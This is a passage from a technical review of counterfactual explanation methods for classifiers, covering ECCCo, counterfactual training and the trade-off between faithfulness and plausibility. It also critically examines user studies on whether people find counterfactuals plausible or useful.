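Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets, including credit records, California house prices, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They compared ordinary neural networks with *joint energy models*, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. The variant ECCCo+ searches among the data's main principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The table shows the results for California housing, using ensembles of each kind of model. Lower scores are better, but unfaithfulness scores can be compared only within a model, because each model generates its own samples.

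| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty-based search | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Plain gradient search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

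For the ordinary networks, ECCCo was the most faithful method and the least plausible. Its implausibility was 72% higher than the plain search's, and more than twice as high on the Give Me Some Credit data. The paper's statement that ECCCo substantially improves plausibility on both datasets is true only for the joint energy models. With those models, REVISE and ECCCo were almost equally unfaithful and differed little in plausibility. This supports the claim that faithfulness and plausibility conflict mainly when the classifier has learned an unrealistic picture of the data.

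The gains in faithfulness were often small. For the ordinary networks in the table, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 9% lower than the plain search's. On MNIST with a simple network, unfaithfulness fell from 0.247 to 0.243, while implausibility rose from 0.344 to 0.420. With a convolutional network, ECCCo and REVISE both scored 0.248 for unfaithfulness. ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure because its energy term and the samples used for scoring come from the same logits, a bias Altmeyer acknowledges in his thesis.

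The energy term accounts for nearly all of the gain in faithfulness. On the housing data with ordinary networks, removing it raised unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 4.03, while removing the conformal term raised it only to 3.70. The researchers nevertheless describe the conformal term as important for faithfulness.

ECCCo+ is a compromise, but it partly brings back the original problem. In the smile example, the main principal component gives equal weight to smile and opacity. A search restricted to that component would widen the smile as much as it raised the opacity, even though the classifier ignores the smile. Plain ECCCo would change only the opacity.

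*Looking in the mirror* (2025), which proposes a counterfactual method for image classifiers, cites a call to put faithfulness before plausibility. This order makes sense for an auditor because a faithful but implausible counterfactual is evidence of how the model behaves.

### Changing the model

If faithful counterfactuals look absurd, the developer can try to improve the classifier. *Counterfactual Training*, the 2026 paper by Altmeyer and colleagues, uses the absurd counterfactuals as training material. Its objective is

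$$\min_\theta \; L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E_\theta(x^+ \mid y') - E_\theta(x' \mid y')\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} R$$

where x⁺ is a real case from the target class and x′ is a counterfactual for the current classifier. In each round of training, the program searches for counterfactuals for a random selection of cases. It then adjusts the classifier to lower the energy of the real cases and raise that of the counterfactuals. For example, if a real accepted applicant has a logit of 2 and the counterfactual has a logit of 5, the bracket equals 3. Training shrinks it by raising the first logit and lowering the second. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two effects balance.

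The term L_adv reuses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples while the change to each feature is still tiny, training the classifier to keep the input's original label. R penalises large energies because they would make training unstable.

The method can also make a classifier rely less on features that people can't change. If age is immutable, the program gives the real case the counterfactual's age before comparing them, so training can improve realism only through the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this lowers a linear classifier's relative sensitivity to the protected feature if the classes are Gaussian with the same spread and no correlations between features.

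They tested the method on nine datasets, four of them artificial, and compared it with conventional training of the same type of network. They generated the counterfactuals using ECCCo without its conformal term. Cost in the table is the L1 distance to a valid counterfactual when some features are protected.

| Dataset | Implausibility | Maximum mean discrepancy | Cost with protected features | Validity, conventional | Validity, counterfactual training |
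|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | −59% | −94% | −43% | 51% | 100% |
| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| Census | 0% | −34% | −4% | 99% | 68% |
| MNIST | −6% | +70% | +35% | 100% | 100% |

The changes in implausibility and cost on the census data are not statistically significant, and neither is the rise in maximum mean discrepancy on MNIST. The reduction of up to 90% that the paper highlights comes from the artificial circles dataset. On three of the four real tabular datasets, average implausibility fell by about 10%.

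The plausibility scores cover only valid counterfactuals. On the census and credit card data, about 30% of searches found none after counterfactual training, so part of the apparent gain in plausibility could come from excluding the hardest cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals, and that a valid counterfactual may require too large a change to be useful. Their reply is reasonable, but a refused applicant still gets no advice when the search fails.

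The trained networks resisted adversarial attacks much better. Their accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Training takes longer, but using the method only for the second half also helped.

One comparison supports the original objection to REVISE. When REVISE supplied the counterfactuals for training, plausibility usually improved less and sometimes got worse. This is probably because the autoencoder had already made the counterfactuals realistic, which left less of the classifier's own error to correct.

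Plausible counterfactuals don't guarantee that a classifier uses the right features. If most smiling faces in the data carry a watermark, counterfactual training should make the classifier less likely to label a face as smiling because of the watermark alone. But the training doesn't penalize using the watermark along with the smile, because smiling faces with watermarks are typical of the data.

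### Auditing and advice

A similar dispute concerns *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each contributes as it is added to the others. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version of Shapley values depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the interventional version, which changes features independently, suits debugging, while the conditional version suits measuring predictive importance in the observed data. In the smile example, if a photograph is one standard deviation above average in both smile and watermark opacity, the interventional version gives the watermark all the credit. With Gaussian features, the conditional version gives the smile 40% of the credit, because a smile helps predict the watermark.

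König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, likewise argue that the right counterfactual explanation depends on what it is used for. An auditor needs explanations that are as faithful to the model as possible, including its behaviour outside the data. Advice has to be achievable and lasting, which depends on facts the model doesn't contain.

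One example is a model that predicts the insurance risk of a car. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so the model predicts a lower risk for minivans. A faithful explanation might therefore recommend buying one. This would lower the predicted risk, but it wouldn't make anyone drive more carefully. If many people followed the advice, minivans would stop indicating careful drivers, and a refitted model would no longer predict a lower risk for them.

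König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. This requires a causal model of how the features and the outcome arise. If the equation for the outcome is unknown, they suggest recommending changes only to the outcome's causes, which still requires knowing the causal graph. Even people who improve their real outcome may be turned down if the good being allocated is scarce and the threshold rises as more people qualify.

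Their argument justifies giving applicants something other than the most faithful counterfactual, but plausibility alone doesn't solve the problem they describe. A careful driver with a minivan is an ordinary case, so the bad advice passes every test based on the distribution of real cases.

In an early draft, Altmeyer concedes that relying on a separate generative model isn't necessarily a problem when the aim is recourse, as long as that model is good. He takes a stricter position in his later thesis, where he recommends "faithful first, plausible second" for all explanations and accepts unfaithful recommendations as a short-term solution at best.

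The earlier position seems more reasonable for an individual applicant. If the advice is valid and she can follow it, she gets the loan whether or not the advice reveals how the model works. Unfaithful advice can still waste her effort, for example by including changes to features the model doesn't use. Yet some of those changes may help her if the lender later adopts a model that does use them. The thesis is more convincing about lenders and regulators, who could mistake sensible advice for evidence of a sensible model.

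König and colleagues suggest giving people advice and, on request, audit explanations, but guaranteeing only the advice. The insurer would then disclose that its model favours minivans, but would not promise a lower premium to anyone who buys one. They argue that the two kinds of explanation would converge if the model could predict risk accurately from the causes of risk alone.

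## Whether people find these counterfactuals plausible and useful

The measures described so far compare a counterfactual with a dataset, but a refused applicant judges it against her own situation and what she knows about people like her. Her judgement is the counterfactual's perceived plausibility, which may differ from every computed score. Researchers have seldom checked whether it does. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which fewer than a third of the papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users, and only 7% compared rival methods.

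### What makes a counterfactual seem plausible

Suppose two passengers miss their flights, the first by five minutes and the second by half an hour. People tend to find it more plausible that the first passenger could have caught his flight. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people can more easily imagine him catching it (recounted in Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017, *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*).

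This explanation has not held up well. Repeatedly imagining the same alternative should make it easier to imagine, and therefore more plausible, but Stanley and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition made it less plausible. In *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) studied how people imagine their own past going differently and found that plausibility did not depend on how hard the alternative was to imagine.

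There is more support for similarity, the idea that Wachter and colleagues took from David Lewis. *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) reports seven studies with 6,405 participants. People found a counterfactual event more plausible when the imagined world seemed more like the actual one.

Other psychologists equate plausibility with subjective probability, or with how well a scenario fits what a person already knows. In Goulding and Friedman's *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, some participants rated whether 80 events, ranging from ordinary to impossible, were possible. Others rated whether the same events resembled ones known to have happened. The average ratings from the two groups were strongly correlated.

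These accounts compare the counterfactual with something other than the data manifold. The technical literature calls similarity to what happened "proximity". In the running example, P is 4 away from the refused applicant and Q is 6 away, so someone who judges by similarity should find P more plausible, although Q is a real case and P lies in a gap. Subjective probability is more like density, but it depends on the person's own experience. A 19-year-old with an income of $400,000 may seem ordinary to a football agent but absurd to a lender. Goulding and Friedman's result resembles a measure of distance to the nearest real cases, except that the cases are those a person has heard of rather than the training data.

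The review article *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* combines similarity with prior knowledge. On its account, a counterfactual should require the fewest independent changes to the actual circumstances and fit as well as possible with what came before. Getting a degree and becoming four years older are two changes in a data table, but a person may see them as one independent change, because a degree takes time. Counting changes this way is closer to causal feasibility than to density.

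### Learning to feed aliens

In 2022, Kuhl and colleagues tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals or from the closest ones. They used a game set in an invented world so that no player could have relevant knowledge. Players look after a pack of aliens and decide how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them, which makes the pack grow or shrink. Plant 2 helps only if the player also gives one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 make no difference.

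Each player made 12 feeding choices. After every second choice, the game showed the last two choices along with counterfactuals, menus that would have produced better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals. The other saw only menus from the model's training data, in effect a real-instance method. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more, because training cases might give players a better idea of how the data were distributed.

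They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 26 for answering too quickly, failing attention checks or giving the same response throughout. That left 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Contrary to expectation, players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs. The gap in the last round was large, at 1.10 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

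The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. The two groups did not differ significantly over the game as a whole (p = 0.112), although the gap changed significantly from round to round (p = 0.017). Kuhl and colleagues also report a significant gap of 0.69 standard deviations in round 11. However, the printed t values for the last two rounds seem to be swapped, and the p-value of 0.012 for round 11 matches an uncorrected test. Correcting for 12 rounds would raise it to about 0.14.

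The gap appeared late partly because each round multiplies the size of the pack, so small advantages compound. A pack of 10 that grows by 5% a round has 18 aliens after 12 rounds, while one that grows by 10% has 31. The large effect at the end may therefore reflect slightly better choices throughout.

Players' answers in the survey after the game did not differ significantly between the groups.

| Average result | Closest | Plausible |
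|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about relevant plants, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct answers about irrelevant plants, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Feedback helped to increase the pack (higher is better) | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Player could make use of the feedback (higher is better) | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| Feedback would help other players (higher is better) | 3.75 | 3.65 |

The group with the larger packs was no better at identifying which plants mattered. Its score for relevant plants was not significantly above the 2.5 expected from guessing, while the plausible group's score was.

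Kuhl and colleagues suggest that novices in an invented world don't know what is typical there, so a menu from the training data seems no more plausible to them than any other. Players may instead have judged plausibility by similarity, in which case the closest counterfactuals would have seemed more plausible. This fits the psychological research, but nobody asked the players how plausible the menus seemed. Kuhl and colleagues also mention that a near miss may motivate people to improve and that larger differences may be harder to take in.

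The way the researchers generated the data suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the constraint just removed most of the nearby menus. They started with a set that contained every possible combination 100 times, then trained the model on a sample of 10,922 cases. If they drew this sample at random, no region of the data was denser than any other and no plants tended to go together. Players then had no typical menus to learn, and even an expert on these aliens would have had no reason to find the training cases more realistic than other combinations.

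That would make the feedback less informative. Suppose a player gives three leaves each of plants 2 and 4 and nothing else. Removing one leaf of plant 4 would let plant 2 take effect, and the closest counterfactual can show exactly this change. The training data contain at most a third of all combinations, so the resulting menu is probably missing from them. The player would then see a menu that also changes other plants, including ones that don't matter.

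The experiment therefore supports the view that people learn more easily from small changes. It provides little evidence about whether realism helps when the data have a structure worth learning, as loan records do. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusion to novices exploring an unfamiliar system. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reports a separate experiment with the same game, in which players who received counterfactuals did better than those who received no explanation.

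### Counterfactuals that people draw

Delaney and colleagues instead had people make the counterfactuals. They trained one neural network on MNIST's handwritten digits and another on QuickDraw, a collection of doodles of everyday things. They then gave people misclassified images and a digital pen and eraser. A participant might learn that the network had mistaken a 5 for a 3, and then edit the image to help the network label it correctly. Five people each edited 30 doodles in a pilot, and 42 computer science students each edited 50 digits in the main study.

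The researchers averaged all the edits of each image into a single picture and compared it with the results of four algorithms. These were a plain gradient search like that of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method, REVISE, and CEM-PN, which looks for sparse changes and uses an autoencoder to stay near the data.

On the digits, people made significantly larger changes than the plain search, CEM-PN and the prototype method, by both L1 and L2 distance. REVISE made larger changes than people did by L1 distance, and changes of about the same size by L2. The half of the students who were told to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than the algorithms that aim for small changes.

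The next table gives the plausibility scores, with the result for digits first and doodles second in each cell. The probability is the network's average confidence in the correct label with dropout on, and the spread is the standard deviation of that confidence. The local outlier factor is in a form centred on zero, where higher is better. For substitutability, the researchers trained a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on the counterfactuals alone. A score of 50% means this classifier was half as accurate as one trained on typical cases chosen by an algorithm.

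| Measure | Plain gradient search | CEM-PN | Prototype method | REVISE | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (higher is better) | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
| Spread (lower is better) | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.02 |
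| Outlier score (higher is better) | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Substitutability (higher is better) | 43% / 41% | 43% / 41% | 49% / 46% | 46% / 49% | 50% / 56% |

The network was far more confident about people's edits than about any algorithm's counterfactuals. On the other measures, people's lead was often small or absent. For digits, people's edits beat the prototype method on substitutability by less than one percentage point, and both REVISE and the prototype method had better outlier scores. For doodles, people came first on only two of the five measures. REVISE's doodle results are inflated because they exclude the many images for which it found no counterfactual.

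Delaney and colleagues also measured how closely each counterfactual resembled prototypes of the correct class. They counted two images as similar if training on either would adjust the network in a similar direction. By this measure, people's edits were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's, for both digits and doodles. In one example, where the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it, while the algorithms made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

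Averaging the edits may have made them look more typical than they were, because it smooths out each person's quirks. But averaging can't explain how large the edits were, since the averaged image is at most as far from the original as the individual edits are on average.

The instructions may also explain the large edits. Participants had to help a program whose decision boundary they couldn't see, so it made sense to draw an unmistakable 5 rather than risk too small an edit. The large edits may reflect caution about the program more than a belief about what makes a good explanation. Nobody rated the finished images, so the study shows what people produce, which may differ from what they would like to receive.

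These results can be reconciled with those from the Alien Zoo. The students knew what a 5 looks like and could move towards that prototype, whereas the zookeepers had no prototype. Also, even the smallest change in the game is a visible leaf, while in an image it may be a scatter of faint dots from which people learn nothing. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people do make minimal changes, but count them in meaningful parts rather than pixels. For example, adding rotor blades to a helicopter alters many pixels but only one part.

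### Telling real houses from constructed ones

*Capturing Users' Reality* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2021) asked people directly whether counterfactuals seemed real. The model sorted German houses into eight price ranges, using a dataset of 44,957 houses for sale. The researchers built a synthetic method that penalizes both distance and low density, and compared it with a Wachter-style search they had adapted to handle categories.

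One of their examples is a house built in 1958 that needs renovation and falls in the €200,000 to €350,000 range. The density-guided counterfactual moves it to the €600,000 to €800,000 range by adding 7 square metres and two parking spaces, replacing central heating with floor heating, and changing the condition to well kept. The density-guided counterfactuals were less sparse than those from the Wachter-style search, changing a median of six features compared with three.

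In the test, 46 students each rated ten houses near their place of study. Some were counterfactuals, some were real houses from the dataset, and others were fakes that the researchers made by drawing each feature separately at random. The ratings ran from 0 (not real, or not typical) to 3 (real, or typical).

| Type of house | Perceived realism | Perceived typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Density-guided counterfactual | 1.78 | 1.32 |
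| Real house | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Wachter-style counterfactual | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Random assembly of features | 1.06 | 0.82 |

Students found the density-guided counterfactuals significantly more realistic and typical than the Wachter-style ones, and couldn't reliably tell them from real houses. This is the most direct evidence that a density penalty makes counterfactuals seem more plausible, and that a synthetic counterfactual can seem as realistic as a real case.

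However, the average realism rating rose by only 0.28 points, even though the median density-guided counterfactual had an estimated density about 550 times that of its Wachter-style counterpart. Ratings for the Wachter-style counterfactuals were already more than two thirds of the way from those for the random assemblies to those for the real houses. Real houses scored only 1.70 out of 3, so the students were often unsure about those too.

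The students also saw pairs of houses in different price ranges and rated whether the differences between them explained the difference in price. The density-guided counterfactual got the higher rating in 63% of comparisons. In 63% of comparisons, students also thought it was the one that changed too many features. Neither result was significant at the 5% level. The real houses in the rating task were not counterfactuals for a particular house, so the study doesn't show whether a nearest unlike neighbour would explain a price better than a constructed case. Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2023) later reported in *User-centric explainable AI* that users found their method's counterfactuals more realistic, typical and feasible than existing ones.

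### Whether computed scores predict people's ratings

If the usual measures capture what people value, people should give higher ratings to counterfactuals with better scores. Liedeker and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 167, each of whom rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying.

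People hardly distinguished between the five qualities they rated. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the ratings, so a high rating for plausibility may often have meant only that the person liked the explanation. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five ratings into one quality score and compared it with seven computed measures.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with perceived quality (r = 0.307), accounting for about 9% of the variation. The other six measures, including distance to the nearest training cases, all had correlations weaker than 0.1. The trust score depends on how clearly a case belongs to its class, and people also seem to aim for this clarity when they edit images.

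Even the direction of this correlation is uncertain. The questionnaire used 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale. The average for understandability, 1.87, was the lowest of the five, which makes most sense if low numbers still meant approval. If the correlations used the same coding, people tended to like counterfactuals less when their trust scores were higher. Under either coding, the other measures were almost unrelated to the ratings overall.

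The overall figures also don't show the differences between datasets. For mushrooms, counterfactuals that were farther from the training data or the original, or that changed more features, tended to get lower numbers on several ratings, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if they had reversed the scale. All the mushroom features are categories, so each change adds the same amount to the L1 distance from the original, and proximity and sparsity are the same measure in different units. For obesity, the trust score and two other measures correlated positively with several ratings. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

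Combining the measures didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of predictive model. On average, each kind did worse than guessing the mean rating. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best result accounted for 33% of the variation, but this was the best of many combinations tested on only 25 counterfactuals.

The study's design makes the absence of a correlation less conclusive. All the counterfactuals came from the prototype method, which is designed to keep every result near the target class. If none were wildly implausible, implausibility gave people little reason to rate them differently. The study was also small, with only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation within a dataset only if the correlation was 0.5 or stronger. For all 85 together, the threshold was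 about 0.3. The results count against using these measures as substitutes for people's judgement, but they don't rule out a weaker connection. Most laypeople also have little idea which combinations of odour and cap colour occur in mushrooms, so some participants may have been in much the same position as the zookeepers.

People's own judgements of realism seem to predict their satisfaction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings from about 200 people and found that feasibility and trust were the best predictors. Feasibility meant that the changes were both realistic and actionable, so the result doesn't separate realism from whether a person could make the change. People could also have rated an explanation higher on every quality because they liked it overall, as may have happened in Liedeker and colleagues'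 study.

### Explanations based on people's own data

Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, tested explanations on a subject participants knew well, their own shopping. A recommender system suggested shops to 20 bank customers based on their card payments. Each counterfactual listed shops whose removal from the customer's history would have lowered the suggestion's rank. Only some versions used a density model, trained on customers' spending, to make the altered history more likely.

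The customers rated the explanations from 1 (makes no sense) to 6 (makes perfect sense), and every version averaged above 4. Among the three versions that required the same drop in the suggestion's score, the one without a density model did significantly better than the two with one. Two other versions required the suggestion to fall by five places, and for these the density model made no detectable difference.

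Length is a more likely reason than Kuhl and colleagues' explanation, which doesn't apply here because people know their own shopping habits. The winning version listed 3.0 shops on average, while the others listed between 3.4 and 4.4, and customers said they preferred shorter lists. The winner also beat one of the longer versions that had no density model. Some long lists still scored highly when they captured a customer's habits well.

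A density model may also measure the wrong kind of likelihood. It scores how common a spending history is among all customers, but each customer was judging whether the explanation fitted her own spending. Černý and colleagues' introductory example has the same ambiguity. Someone who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars would find it more believable that she might have given it three than one, because three is closer to four, however common either rating is among other viewers.

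Closeness alone doesn't reliably predict what people choose either. In a pilot with 20 participants, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred counterfactuals matched those selected by proximity in only 64% of cases. The researchers then studied 41 people over two days in realistic credit scenarios. They used the results to build a two-stage model of how users evaluate and select counterfactuals, which predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy.

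Neither Liedeker and colleagues nor Černý and colleagues showed people retrieved real cases, so recent work adds little to the comparison of real and synthetic counterfactuals. Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals that give ranges instead of single values. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, they note that there are still almost no experiments comparing subtypes of explanation.

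### Convincing advice and useful advice

A counterfactual can convince people without helping them. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Kuhl and colleagues cite the same experiment as support for counterfactuals, which helped users identify which feature the app relied on and made the app seem easier to understand. But the explanations did not make users better at predicting the right answer in new cases, and users followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

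Greater reliance on counterfactuals benefits a loan applicant only if the suggestions are sound, which matters for studies that treat reliance as a sign of success. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (2025), for example, compared DiCE with UFCE, a method that takes users' feedback into account, and found that participants relied significantly more on UFCE's suggestions. If realistic counterfactuals are more persuasive, they will also make an applicant more likely to follow advice that won't lead to approval under the lender's next model.
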